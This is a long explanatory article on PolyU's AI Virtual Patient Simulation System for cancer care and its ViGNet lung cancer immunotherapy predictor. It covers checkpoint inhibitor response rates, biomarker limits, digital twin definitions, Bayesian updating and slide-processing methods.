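# The PolyU AI Virtual Patient Simulation System for Cancer Treatment

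## What PolyU announced and the medical problem it addresses

A research team at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) has developed the AI Virtual Patient Simulation System, which is software for cancer and critical care. It gathers a patient's medical records into a computer model of that patient, which doctors can use to compare possible treatments. PolyU (2026) announced the system on 13 August 2026. Lawrence Chan, an associate professor in the university's Department of Health Technology and Informatics, leads the team.

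The PolyU system gives healthcare staff a platform that combines genomic data, medical images, pathology reports, laboratory results and clinical records. Patients use a mobile app to upload records, log daily symptoms and follow their health status. Both rely on what PolyU calls a "digital twin", a model of the individual patient that changes as new data arrive.

According to PolyU, the system gives doctors a fuller view of a patient's condition, tracks changes in real time and predicts how well different cancer treatments may work. Chan says it can also serve as a "monitoring sentinel", alerting staff when biomarkers or symptoms look abnormal. Predicting what a drug will do to a particular tumour is a scientific problem on which researchers have made only partial progress, and it is much harder than putting records side by side, which is mostly data engineering.

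Chan gave a public talk on the system in Hong Kong on 27 May, before the August announcement. The talk is listed in the programme for Saint Francis University's *Seminar Series on Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Science and Dental Science* (2026), where a short description promises early detection and personalised treatment through "simulated cases and predictive analytics". PolyU's *Competitions and Events* also includes an algorithm Chan developed that combines genomic or other markers to predict cancer response and relapse, but PolyU does not say whether the new system uses it.

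### Lung cancer and checkpoint inhibitors

Lung cancer is the only disease for which PolyU offers a concrete result. The American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Lung Cancer* estimates about 229,410 new cases and 124,990 deaths in the United States in 2026, roughly one in five cancer deaths. About 77% of lung cancers are non-small cell lung cancer (NSCLC), whose main types are adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Another 13% are small cell lung cancer, which behaves differently and needs different treatment.

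Many patients with advanced NSCLC now receive an immune checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that acts on the immune system and leaves the tumour itself alone. T cells, the immune cells that kill infected or abnormal cells, carry a surface protein called PD-1. When PD-1 binds to a partner protein, PD-L1, on another cell, the T cell receives an "off" signal and does not kill that cell. This normally protects healthy tissue. As the National Cancer Institute's *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors* explains, some tumours produce large amounts of PD-L1 and so turn the T cell response down. A checkpoint inhibitor attaches to PD-1 or PD-L1 and keeps the two from binding, which leaves the T cell free to attack. (Other drugs in the class block a different checkpoint protein, CTLA-4.)

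The best-known of these drugs is pembrolizumab, sold as Keytruda, which blocks PD-1. According to Wang's *How Decades of NCI Support Led to Groundbreaking Discoveries*, it is approved in more than 43 cancer settings. The mechanism suggests why it often fails, since removing an "off" signal helps only if T cells that recognise the tumour are present and can reach it.

### How many patients benefit

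Oncologists usually measure response to treatment on scans. A partial response means that the total diameter of the measured tumours has shrunk by at least 30%, and a complete response means that they have disappeared. *How many people in the US are eligible for and respond to checkpoint inhibitors* (Haslam, Olivier and Prasad, 2025) estimated that 56.55% of US patients with advanced or metastatic cancer were eligible for a checkpoint inhibitor in 2023 and that 20.13% of all such patients would respond. These figures imply a response rate of about 36% among eligible patients.

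A companion abstract, *Updated estimates of eligibility and response*, breaks the estimate down by tumour type. Eligible NSCLC patients with PD-L1 levels of 50% or less made up 13.28% of all advanced-cancer patients, and responders in this group made up 4.78%, or 36 responders per 100 eligible patients. For NSCLC patients with PD-L1 above 50%, the shares were 4.42% and 1.99%, or 45 per 100. These numbers are optimistic because the calculation multiplies cancer deaths by the response rates on the drugs' labels and, where several drugs are approved for the same use, takes the highest rate.

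Shrinkage on a scan may not last, so survival figures matter as well. *Real-World Long-Term Outcomes of First-Line Pembrolizumab* (2026), by Machado, Grillo and colleagues, pooled 12 studies of routine care covering 17,506 patients. The patients had high PD-L1 and received pembrolizumab alone as their first treatment, which is standard for this group. From published survival curves covering 3,744 of them, the team estimated that 66.9% were alive after one year and 29.0% after five. Among the 1,558 patients with data on progression, 41.6% were alive without their cancer having worsened at one year, and 20.3% at three. A minority therefore does well for years, but more than half had progressed or died within a year, even though their PD-L1 results made them the best candidates for the drug.

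Treating a patient who will not respond can harm them as well as waste money on the drug. Removing the restraints on the immune system can inflame the lungs, liver or heart muscle, and in the three studies where Machado and colleagues could pool side effects, 12% of patients had severe ones. The patient also loses time in which another treatment might have worked better. In a few patients, the tumour grows much faster after treatment starts, a pattern doctors call hyperprogressive disease and cannot yet fully explain. The opposite error is at least as serious, since a patient wrongly labelled a non-responder may miss years of remission. Any tool that predicts response must therefore be judged on both kinds of mistake.

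### Why the current tests select patients imperfectly

Doctors already have tests for this purpose, and the most familiar measures PD-L1. A laboratory stains a slice of tumour tissue with an antibody that sticks to PD-L1, and a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cells that are stained. Patients with higher percentages do better on average. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Immunotherapy Efficacy in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the test's modest accuracy to several causes. Laboratories use different antibodies and cut-offs, and pathologists disagree about the same slide. PD-L1 levels also vary within one tumour, between tumours in the same patient and over time, so a small biopsy may not represent the disease as a whole.

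In small hospital studies, PD-L1 can look like a weak predictor of response to treatment. *PD-L1 Expression as a Predictor of Time to Progression* (2026) had PD-L1 and response data for 78 patients with metastatic NSCLC. Among those with PD-L1 below 50%, 69.8% responded to treatment that included a checkpoint inhibitor, compared with 65.7% of those at or above 50%. This sample is too small to show that the test is useless, because the data are consistent with anything from a 17-point advantage for the high group to a 25-point advantage for the low group. The comparison is also hard to interpret because doctors often add chemotherapy when PD-L1 is lower, and chemotherapy shrinks tumours by itself.

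Response rates also differ widely between hospital populations. A Serbian study, *Clinical Outcomes and Immune-Related Adverse Events in Metastatic Non-Squamous NSCLC* (2026), followed 107 patients with PD-L1 between 1% and 49% who received pembrolizumab with chemotherapy. Only 24.3% responded, about a third of the rate in the other study's low PD-L1 group. The two populations are not closely matched, and more than a quarter of the Serbian patients were in noticeably poor general health. Still, a gap this large is a reason for caution about any predictor trained on patients from one or two hospitals.

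Tumour mutational burden, the other common measure, is the number of mutations per million letters of tumour DNA, excluding inherited variants. Mutated genes can produce altered proteins, and the more of these a tumour makes, the more likely T cells are to recognise one as foreign. Several trials have found that patients with a higher burden benefit more, but Cao and colleagues note that the strength of the link varies with the assay, the threshold and the patients, and that some early NSCLC studies found no positive link at all. The reference method, sequencing all the protein-coding parts of the genome, is also expensive.

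Combining PD-L1 and mutational burden does not solve the problem, because some tumours that score high on both fail to respond and some that score low on both shrink. Among other things, the tests miss where the immune cells are. Cao and colleagues describe "inflamed" tumours, which T cells have entered in large numbers and which generally respond better. In "excluded" tumours the T cells stay at the edges, and in "desert" tumours there are hardly any. A mutation count doesn't show this arrangement and a PD-L1 percentage shows very little of it, but a pathologist can see much of it on an ordinary tissue slide.

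This is the case for combining several kinds of data about one patient, known as multimodal data. AuntMinnie's *Can CT radiomics predict NSCLC immunotherapy response?* reported results for DyAM, an earlier NSCLC model that combines data in this way. It gave them as AUCs, where the AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen responder above a randomly chosen non-responder, so guessing gives 0.5. Mutational burden alone reached 0.61, measurements from CT scans 0.64 and the PD-L1 score 0.73, while all of them together reached 0.80. The improvement over PD-L1 is useful but not dramatic. It came from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back part of one dataset for testing, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would work for patients elsewhere.

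Researchers were combining data types to predict immunotherapy response well before August 2026, and DyAM is one example. PolyU contrasts its system with medical AI tools that rely on a single CT scan, a genomic report or static clinical data, and many tools do fit that description. If the PolyU system is novel, it is more likely because it keeps the combined data up to date and uses it to compare treatments.

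### How a model reads a slide and a gene profile

Combining a tissue slide with gene measurements takes some preparation because their raw data have nothing in common. A whole-slide image is a digital scan of a stained tissue slice and is far too large for most neural networks to process whole, so software cuts it into small squares called patches. In *HisCMCL* (2026), a model that predicts gene activity from tissue slides, each patch measures 224 by 224 pixels.

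An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an input into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the input for the rest of the model. *HisCMCL* uses an encoder called UNI, which was already trained on a wide range of pathology slides. UNI reduces each patch, about 150,000 colour values, to an embedding of 1,024 numbers, none of which has an assigned meaning. Patches with similar tissue tend to get similar embeddings, so later layers of the network can learn which patterns go with which outcome.

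A gene expression profile measures how active each of many genes is in a tissue sample. It can show, for example, that genes typical of active T cells are expressed somewhere in the sample. But a standard profile is made from ground-up tissue, so unlike the slide, it cannot show whether those T cells are among the tumour cells or outside them. A separate encoder turns the profile into its own embedding. Once the slide and the profile are both lists of numbers, a model can compare and merge them.

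PolyU's team took this approach with its lung cancer model, the Visual-Global Relation Fusion Network (ViGNet). ViGNet uses slide images, gene expression profiles and a short text naming the type of cancer to predict whether a patient with non-small cell lung cancer will respond to immunotherapy.

Combining slides with gene data does not guarantee a better answer. *End-to-End Multimodal Multiple Instance Learning for Cancer Histopathology Classification with Dual-Attention Fusion* (2026) compared slides alone, gene data alone and both together on the simpler task of classifying tumours. For NSCLC, gene data alone did well, and adding slides raised the scores further. For a type of brain tumour, the combined model scored higher than slides alone, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so chance could account for the difference.

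### Three meanings of "virtual patient"

The PolyU system's name can be confusing because "virtual patient" has at least two other established uses in medicine. *AI-Powered Virtual Patients for Healthcare*, a student research project at HKUST, another Hong Kong university, includes all three.

In medical education, a virtual patient is a simulated person whom students interview for practice. Students at the University of Hong Kong (HKU), for example, practise taking medical histories with its "AI virtual patients" app, which grew out of a chatbot that two HKU doctors began developing in 2020 for students who could not attend hospital classes during the pandemic. The patient is fictional, so the chatbot's answers only need to be medically plausible.

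Drug developers use the term "virtual patient" for a member of a simulated population. They generate many artificial patients who vary in realistic ways, then test a drug or trial design on them by computer, which is called an in-silico trial. The simulated group has to resemble a real one on average, but no individual in it needs to match a real person.

The PolyU system models a specific, real patient to inform that patient's treatment, so it has to meet a much harder standard than teaching chatbots or simulated trial populations do. A model can accurately reproduce the average response of a thousand people and still be wrong about the patient being treated, who bears the consequences. Success with chatbots or simulated populations is therefore weak evidence that a patient-specific model works.

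### An announced platform and a published model

Outsiders can check far more about ViGNet than about the platform. The only public sources on the platform, the app and the patient model behind them are PolyU's announcement and the brief description of Chan's talk in May. PolyU does not name any hospital that uses the system, give a number of patients or report any test of its treatment simulations. ViGNet has a paper in *Medical Image Analysis*. A picture credit in Healthcare in Europe's *AI-powered "virtual patient" to advance personalised cancer treatment* attributes the paper to Kong, Wu, Cai and colleagues. The only performance figure in the announcement, 82.55% "discrimination performance", is for how well ViGNet predicts response to immunotherapy in NSCLC.

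PolyU presents ViGNet as a step "to advance the application of this technology in cancer care", but does not say whether the platform runs ViGNet or the two projects only share a team and a goal. Until PolyU explains the connection, the 82.55% figure is evidence only about ViGNet. Even if the platform runs ViGNet, the figure would support only one of the platform's predictions, for one group of drugs in one kind of cancer.

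## How separate records become one updated patient model

PolyU has not published how its software turns a patient's records and app entries into one patient model. Other groups have built comparable systems, and their papers describe the work in detail.

### The inputs

The PolyU platform's inputs differ in form and in how often they change. A genomic report describes one tissue sample, often from the time of diagnosis, and many patients never have a second report. A CT or MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of brightness values, and the hospital may repeat the scan every few weeks or months. A pathology report is a specialist's written interpretation of tissue. Laboratory results are dated numbers, usually from blood taken at a treatment visit. Clinical records mix coded entries, such as diagnoses and drug doses, with free-text notes. Patients' own entries can arrive daily, but two people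 may describe the same breathlessness very differently.

Few patients have every kind of data. *Saga* (Li, Tian and Su, 2026) uses the records of 461,370 patients with 12 types of cancer from 112 medical centres, with an average of about 53 dated events per patient. Pathology data were available for 91.3% of the patients, drug treatment data for 63.9%, CT scans for 62.4% and MRI for 36.1%. Some of the patients without drug data probably had surgery alone, and others may have received drugs at a hospital outside the dataset. The model does not use genomic data, although the PolyU platform does.

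### Building one record

The software first has to establish which records belong to the same person. A patient number usually settles this within one hospital, but the numbers differ between hospitals, so the software has to compare names, birth dates and other details that may contain errors. A false match puts another person's scan into the patient's history, and a missed match can hide a whole course of treatment. Li and colleagues merged duplicate identities across centres and excluded records that they could not link reliably. A hospital cannot exclude doubtful records as freely, because one may belong to a patient who needs a decision that day. Patient uploads add to the work because they may duplicate reports that the hospital already holds.

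DICOM is the usual standard for medical images. A DICOM file holds the image and details such as the patient, the date and the position of each slice. HL7 FHIR is a standard for exchanging other health records. It splits them into small units, such as a single prescription or blood result, each with fixed fields. PolyU does not say whether its platform uses either standard.

Software can open files that share a common format, but their contents may still not line up. *A Digital Twin Framework for Per-Fraction Prediction of Normal Tissue Toxicity* (Sud, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a prototype that estimates the risk of side effects during radiotherapy for lung cancer. The PET scans, CT scans, radiation dose maps and organ outlines came from different steps of treatment, so the researchers had to place them all in one coordinate system before they could calculate how much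 radiation the heart, oesophagus and spinal cord had received.

Written and numerical records need a shared vocabulary. Two hospitals may use different names for one drug or different units for one blood test, so Li and colleagues standardised both. *A Semantic Framework for Patient Digital Twins in Chronic Care (2025)* describes a more ambitious approach, an "ontology" that formally defines medical concepts and the relations between them. It connects clinical, genomic, behavioural and psychosocial data. Its developers tried it in melanoma but left images and live sensor data for later work.

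The software must then put everything on one timeline, which requires two dates for each event. Li and colleagues record when an event happened and when the information became available, and a prediction may use only events for which both dates have passed. For example, if a surgeon takes a biopsy on 1 March and the laboratory reports the genetic result on 15 March, a prediction dated 8 March must not use that result. A developer who ignores the second date will test the model with information that no doctor had at the time, making it look more accurate than it is.

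*TwinWeaver* (Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues, 2026) writes each patient's history as text, in weekly steps, and trains a language model to continue it. Long histories do not fit into the model's input, so the software cuts visits from the middle, always keeps the first one, and repeats the latest results just before the question. This is a practical compromise, but it can leave out a side effect recorded at a middle visit.

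Gaps remain even after careful matching. Sud and colleagues filled in missing measurements with the median from the training patients, which makes patients look typical on the measurements they lack. Li and colleagues marked missing items as missing, so that their model would not treat a missing scan as a normal one. Gaps can also be informative, because doctors order more tests when they are worried, and a model can learn to predict trouble from the number of tests as well as from their results. That pattern may not hold in a hospital with different testing habits.

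Contradictions are harder to deal with. A clinic note may record no cough the same week the patient reports one in the app. For their evaluations, Li and colleagues dropped records with conflicting key dates, which is reasonable in research. A system in daily use would do better to keep both entries, with their sources and dates, and give more weight to the more reliable one.

### Updating with Bayes' rule

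Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far a new result should move an existing estimate. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient's tumour is progressing. This starting estimate is the prior. The patient then has a test that comes back positive in 80% of patients whose tumours are progressing (its sensitivity) and in 10% of those whose tumours are not (its false-positive rate). The test is positive. The rule gives the updated chance, called the posterior:

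P(progressing | positive) = P(positive | progressing) × P(progressing) ÷ P(positive)

P(positive) covers true and false positives together, so the calculation is:

(0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 67%

The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 such patients. Twenty have progressing tumours, and 16 of those test positive. Of the other 80, 8 also test positive, so 16 of the 24 positive results are correct.

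The 67% then becomes the prior for the next result. If a second, independent test of the same quality is negative, the estimate falls to about 31%; if it is positive, the estimate rises to about 94%. The software does not have to decide which test was right when the results conflict, because each result moves the estimate according to the test's accuracy. Duplicate records are dangerous because they can be counted as new evidence. If a patient uploads the first report again and the software treats it as a second test, the estimate rises from 67% to 94% with no new information.

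A tumour that was stable in March may be growing by May. An updating model therefore projects its previous estimate forward using assumptions about how the disease develops, then corrects it each time new data arrive. Weather forecasting works in much the same way.

A cancer twin may apply this to thousands of unknown quantities at once. Pash, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Digital Twins with Quantified Uncertainty for Patient-Specific Decision Making in Oncology*, built one for high-grade glioma, an aggressive brain cancer. It rests on an equation for tumour growth:

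∂u/∂t = ∇·(D∇u) + κu(1 − u) + f

Here u is the fraction of tissue at each point that is tumour. The first term on the right describes tumour cells spreading into nearby tissue at a speed that depends on D. The second describes them multiplying at rate κ until they run out of room. The last term, f, subtracts the cells that radiotherapy and chemotherapy kill.

Doctors cannot measure D and κ directly, and both vary between patients and from place to place in the brain. The team started with a prior based on a group of patients, then used Bayes' rule to find a range of plausible values given one patient's series of MRI scans. They ran the equation forward with 500 samples from that range, and the spread of the forecasts showed how uncertain the prediction was.

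To test the twin, Pash and colleagues held back each patient's last scan and predicted it from the earlier ones. Fitting the model to the individual usually improved the predicted outline of the tumour, though for some patients it made little difference. One patient's tumour shrank in some areas without treatment while it invaded others, and the equation could not reproduce this. When the team simulated that patient's whole course from the first scan, the model wrongly predicted almost complete remission by the second visit. It used the same treatment term f for everyone, and the assumed effect was too strong for this patient. The forecast range did not account for this error because it included uncertainty in D and κ but not in f.

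Bayesian methods also show which parts of a model the data have personalised. *Personalizing neoadjuvant chemotherapy regimens for triple-negative breast cancer* (Christenson, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model fitted to MRI scans from 50 patients. In its example patient, the scans changed the estimates of how fast the tumour cells multiplied and how well the drugs killed them. The estimates of how fast the cells spread and how quickly the body cleared the drugs stayed at their starting values, so those parts of the patient's "twin" still relied on general assumptions.

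Across all 50 patients, predicted and measured changes in tumour volume at the third scan agreed well, with a score of 0.89 where 1 is perfect, but errors for individual patients could still be large. For the same example patient, whom the team chose as typical of the model's errors, the median prediction was 3.61 mL and the measured volume was 1.47 mL.

### Published designs for cancer twins

The brain and breast cancer twins are mechanistic models, which use equations to describe biological processes. Data-driven models instead learn patterns from many patients' records. According to *GAN-enhanced digital twins for biomarker-guided cancer immunotherapy and adoptive cell therapy*, mechanistic models are easier to interpret but hard to fit to individual patients, while data-driven models can use many more kinds of data. PolyU's combination of images, genetic data and text suggests a data-driven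 or hybrid design, though PolyU does not say which.

| Design | Patients | New data that change the prediction | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pash and colleagues | Brain cancer, public dataset | MRI scans | Predicting a held-back final scan |
| Christenson and colleagues | 50 with breast cancer | MRI scans | Predicting the third scan from the first two |
| Sud and colleagues | 8 with lung cancer | PET, CT and radiation dose at each session | Predicting side effects in a patient left out of training |
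| Makarov and colleagues | 93,054 with 20 cancer types | Visits, blood results and treatments | Forecasts for held-back patients and for separate clinical trials |
| Li and colleagues | 461,370 with 12 cancer types | Clinical events, images, pathology and laboratory results | Predictions for later patients and for 24 other centres |

In the last three designs, the software instead adds the new event to the patient's history and runs the trained network again on the longer record, without retraining the network. This is fast, but unlike the Bayesian method, it does not by itself produce a range of plausible values.

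The longer record seems to help. Li and colleagues' model predicted progression within a year with an AUC of 0.882, and removing the patient's earlier history lowered this to 0.842. At centres that had supplied no training data, the full model still reached 0.856. The model's forecasts got worse when it had to build on its own earlier predictions without new data. Over eight predicted events, the average timing error grew from 9.2 to 27.4 days, and it became less accurate about which events would occur.

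Makarov and colleagues forecast blood results up to 13 weeks ahead with about 10% less error than the best competing method. They also ranked patients by their risk of later events. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the rankings averaged 0.703 for death, progression and changes of therapy, but 0.502 for new metastases. Only three cancer types had enough data for the metastasis test, even though the dataset covered 93,054 patients.

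COMPASS is closest to PolyU's promise of frequent updates, since it revises its estimate after every radiotherapy session. Its AUC of 0.90 comes from 24 sets of organ measurements in eight patients, and only ten of those sets involved a side effect. The model identified eight of the ten, so one more miss would have cut its sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Sud and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

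An earlier US programme had aims much like PolyU's. *Exploring approaches for predictive cancer patient digital twins* (Stahlberg, Abdel-Rahman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the five pilot projects that the National Cancer Institute and the Department of Energy started in 2020. Stanford's pilot aimed to combine CT scans, tissue slides and genomic data for lung cancer patients, compare each patient's response with the prediction, and help doctors change treatment when the two differed. By the time of the review, the team had working modules for CT scans and gene expression but had not yet joined them into one model.

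In a pilot, a Georgetown team tried to match real pancreatic cancer patients to simulated ones but could not, because the records did not track tumour response closely enough and many different model settings fitted the same patient. The team concluded that one patient's data lead to a population of possible twins, some of which may respond differently to the same drug. The hospital has to collect the particular measurement that would distinguish these twins, since more computing power does not solve the problem.

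Evidence for digital twins in NSCLC immunotherapy is still at an early stage. *Digital immune twins and AI-integrated multi-omic biomarkers* (Abuhassan, Al-Ameer and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on twins that model a patient's immune response and classes the evidence as computational rather than clinical. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* recommends starting with "partial, bounded" twins that address one question, such as when to stop treatment after a lasting response. PolyU's stated scope is far wider, covering diagnosis, monitoring and treatment assessment in cancer and critical care.

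### Does the PolyU system meet the definition?

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin as a virtual representation that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a real system, is "dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", can make predictions, and informs decisions that realise value. Researchers often use this definition, which requires information to flow both ways. In medicine, the patient's data update the model, the model's predictions influence care, and the results of that care return to the model as new data. A doctor can decide how to act on the predictions.

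The National Academies add that each prediction needs a confidence level. Because the patient, the data and the model all change, developers must also keep checking after launch that the code does what they intended and that the model matches reality well enough for its purpose.

PolyU describes a model of one particular patient that takes in new data, predicts how well treatments may work and supports doctors' decisions. But it has not described its update algorithm, so "continuously updated" could mean that the software recalculates every prediction when a result arrives, or only that the result appears on the doctor's screen.

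PolyU does not mention confidence levels for the platform's predictions either. PolyU says Chan's separate marker algorithm assigns probabilities to the outcomes it simulates, but readers would also need to know how much evidence supports each probability. A 70% chance of response is a much more reliable estimate if it is based on thousands of similar patients rather than five.

PolyU expects data from hospital use to inform drug development, clinical trials and treatment planning, which could help future patients. It does not explain how the system would compare an earlier prediction with what then happened to the same patient, or what it would change if the prediction was wrong.

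Many groups use the term "digital twin" loosely. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) examined 149 studies that claimed to create or evaluate a digital twin of a person. Only 18 met criteria based on the National Academies' definition, and just one of those concerned cancer. The largest group, 56 studies, presented personalised models that were neither updated nor used for decisions. Only two of the 149 explicitly mentioned all the checks the National Academies call for, including measures of uncertainty.

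Tudor and colleagues use "digital shadow" for a model that receives data automatically but does not influence care, and "digital model" for one with no automatic exchange of data. If the PolyU system works as announced, it would count as a digital twin with a doctor in the loop. If it only collects and displays data, it would be better described as a digital shadow. ViGNet alone would not count as a twin, because it works from a slide and a gene profile, and PolyU does not describe updating it later. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* states that even a very detailed baseline gene profile "is not a digital twin".

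### What "real time" can mean

PolyU says that the system tracks changes in a patient's condition in real time. Software can recalculate a prediction within seconds of receiving a result, but if the last scan was six weeks ago, the model shows the tumour as it was then.

Blood results and symptoms can fill some of the gap, but many are weak evidence about the tumour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of patients with progressing tumours report a new cough in a given week, compared with 20% of other patients. By Bayes' rule, a cough would raise a 20% estimate of progression to only about 27%. The same cough the next day would add even less, because it is mostly the same evidence.

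Pash and colleagues tested how scan frequency affects forecasts for a simulated brain cancer patient, comparing MRI every day, every week and every two weeks. More frequent scans improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns. Daily MRI for months is unrealistic for real patients, so the shortage of scans limits the twin more than computing speed does. Fitting the model to a real patient took a median of 14.2 hours on part of a supercomputer, plus about three hours to estimate the uncertainty, which is quick enough if the next scan is weeks away. The National Academies accept this pace and cite a cancer twin that updates after imaging as an example of a slower feedback loop.

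Faster updating makes sense when the relevant measurements are frequent. Eight of the 18 twins that passed Tudor and colleagues' test modelled metabolism, where wearable glucose monitors supply a steady stream of data. In cancer, *Mapping the future of medicine through digital twins* describes a leukaemia model that predicts the side effects of treatment from blood samples, and its predictions improved as new counts arrived. Solid tumours such as lung cancer cannot be measured as directly each day. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that even the MRI-based breast cancer work does not show that real-time prediction works for immunotherapy or acquired drug resistance. Doctors using such a system would need to see the date of the latest scan or biopsy next to each prediction, because showing only the time of the last software update could make old evidence look new.

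## How ViGNet predicts response to immunotherapy

ViGNet uses a slide, a gene expression profile and the cancer type to predict whether a patient with NSCLC will respond to immunotherapy, a much narrower task than a digital twin's. PolyU names two parts of the network, a "multi-scale visual encoder" and a "gene-driven encoder". A picture from the ViGNet paper, reproduced by Healthcare in Europe, also shows two preparatory steps, tissue masking and colour normalisation.

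PolyU's announcement does not explain how the encoders work, how the network combines their outputs or how the team trained it. Most models of this kind follow similar steps, though, and published examples show each step's purpose and the choices developers have to make.

| Step | Why a model needs it | Documented for ViGNet? |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue masking | Much of a slide is bare glass | Yes, in the published picture |
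| Colour normalisation | Laboratories' stains and scanners differ | Yes, in the published picture |
| Cutting the slide into patches | A slide is too large to process whole | General technique |
| Multi-scale visual encoder | Cell detail and tissue layout appear at different magnifications | PolyU names it but gives no design |
| Attention pooling | One prediction has to come from thousands of patches | General technique |
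| Gene-driven encoder | A profile has thousands of values, many of them irrelevant | PolyU names it but gives no design |
| Cancer-type text | The same feature can mean different things in different cancers | PolyU names the input only |
| Fusion, such as cross-attention | Genes and tissue may be more informative together | PolyU says the model combines them, but not how |
| Final classification | The doctor needs an answer about response | PolyU names the task only |

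### Preparing the slide

Laboratories usually stain tumour tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Tissue masking separates the stained tissue from the surrounding glass in the slide image, so that later steps ignore the glass. A simple mask keeps only pixels with enough colour, because bare glass is almost white.

Many developers remove damaged areas at the same stage. *AI-enabled virtual spatial proteomics from histopathology for interpretable biomarker discovery* describes HEX, a model that estimates the locations of particular proteins from an ordinary lung cancer slide. Its developers used colour filters to find and exclude pen marks, tissue folds and blur. If pathologists at one hospital circle tumours in ink and that hospital's patients happen to do well, a network can learn to predict response from the ink.

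Stain colour can mislead a network in the same way. Dye batches, staining times and scanners affect the colour of a slide, so two laboratories can produce different images from the same tumour. A network trained on slides from both may learn to recognise the laboratory by colour and base its predictions on that laboratory's average response rate. Colour normalisation reduces this risk by adjusting the colours of every slide towards a common reference.

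The Reinhard method is one of the simplest ways to do it. Software converts the image to a format that stores brightness separately from colour, then adjusts each channel:

new value = (old value − slide mean) × (reference spread ÷ slide spread) + reference mean

For example, a slide might have a mean brightness of 60 with a spread (standard deviation) of 10, and the reference a mean of 70 with a spread of 15. A pixel with a brightness of 50 becomes (50 − 60) × 1.5 + 70 = 55. The pixel is one standard deviation darker than average both before and after the change. *Multi‐Omics Integration Identifies a CDH3‐Associated Malignant Epithelial State and Immunosuppressive Niche*, a study of thymus tumours, applied this method to slides from its own hospital before using them to test a model trained on a public collection.

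Matching slides to the same average colour reduces differences in staining, but it also removes some of the colour difference caused by immune cells, which matters for immunotherapy. These cells are mostly nucleus, so a tumour full of them looks more purple than one without them. More careful methods estimate the two dyes separately. PolyU does not say which method its team used.

Developers can also train the encoder to ignore colour. *Graph attention-based fusion of pathology images and gene expression*, which describes a model that predicts cancer survival, did this with contrastive learning. The software made altered copies of each patch by distorting the colours, blurring the image, or cropping and enlarging it. Training then pushed the encoder to give copies of the same patch similar embeddings and different patches dissimilar ones. An encoder trained this way cannot rely much on the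 exact shade of purple, because the shade changes from copy to copy.

### Patches and magnification

A surgical tissue sample measuring 20 by 15 millimetres is large but not unusual. At 40× magnification, each pixel covers about 0.25 micrometres (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), so the scan is 80,000 by 60,000 pixels, or 4.8 billion in total. Many image networks take inputs of about 50,000 pixels.

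*Advancing Cancer Prognosis with Hierarchical Fusion of Genomic, Proteomic and Pathology Imaging* (2026) presents a survival model that uses slides, gene data and protein data. The model cuts the tissue on each slide into non-overlapping patches of 512 by 512 pixels at 20× magnification, where a pixel covers about 0.5 micrometres. The 20-by-15-millimetre piece would yield about 4,600 patches. The model's encoder, CONCH, turns each patch into 512 numbers, reducing 1.2 billion pixels to about 2.4 million numbers. Patients with advanced lung cancer often have only a needle biopsy, which yields far fewer patches.

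The choice of magnification is a trade-off between detail and area. At 40×, a patch 224 pixels wide covers 56 micrometres, or roughly five cells side by side. This is enough to show the shape and texture of nuclei, but too little to show how the tissue is arranged. At 10×, a patch of the same pixel size covers 16 times the area, with much less detail in each cell. It can show whether immune cells have moved in among the tumour cells (an "inflamed" tumour) or stopped at their edge (an "excluded" tumour). A predictor of immunotherapy response therefore has good reason to use both magnifications.

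The most direct way to build a multi-scale encoder is to cut patches at 10×, 20× and 40× around the same point, encode each one and join the embeddings. The extra computation is modest, because the 10× and 20× versions of a slide together add only about 31% to the number of patches at 40×. Another option is to take one patch and collect outputs from several depths of a single network, since early layers tend to represent edges and textures, while later layers tend to represent larger structures.

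A third approach is to train the encoder on several magnifications but use only one for prediction. HEX, for example, processes every slide at 40×, although its underlying image model, MUSK, learned from 10×, 20× and 40× views. An encoder trained this way handles slides from different scanners better, but it does not receive the wider layout as a separate input. PolyU's phrase "multi-scale visual encoder" could describe any of the three approaches, so it does not show how much of the surrounding tissue ViGNet uses.

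### Attention pooling

ViGNet next has to combine thousands of patch embeddings into one summary of the slide. This is hard to learn because the training data include whether each patient responded but not which patches explain the outcome. Learning from such data is called multiple instance learning, in which each patient is a bag of patches and only the bag has a label.

Attention pooling takes a weighted average of the patches and learns the weights from the data. An unweighted average would let large areas of scar or normal lung outweigh a small cluster of immune cells, while keeping only the most striking patch would be unreliable because that patch might be a staining fault. The method comes from *Attention-based deep multiple instance learning*, by Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, which later survival models such as *VGAT* (2025) cite.

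In its basic form, the method first gives each patch k a score:

s_k = wᵀ tanh(V h_k)

Here h_k is the patch's embedding, and V and w hold numbers that the network adjusts during training. The function tanh limits each value to between −1 and 1. The network turns the scores into weights and uses these to combine the embeddings:

a_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

z = Σ_k a_k h_k

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. The slide's summary, z, has the same length as a single patch's embedding.

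If three patches score 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of their scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first number in the three embeddings is 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the first number in z is about 0.66. A plain average would give 0.40, so the weighting brings z closer to the embedding of the highest-scoring patch.

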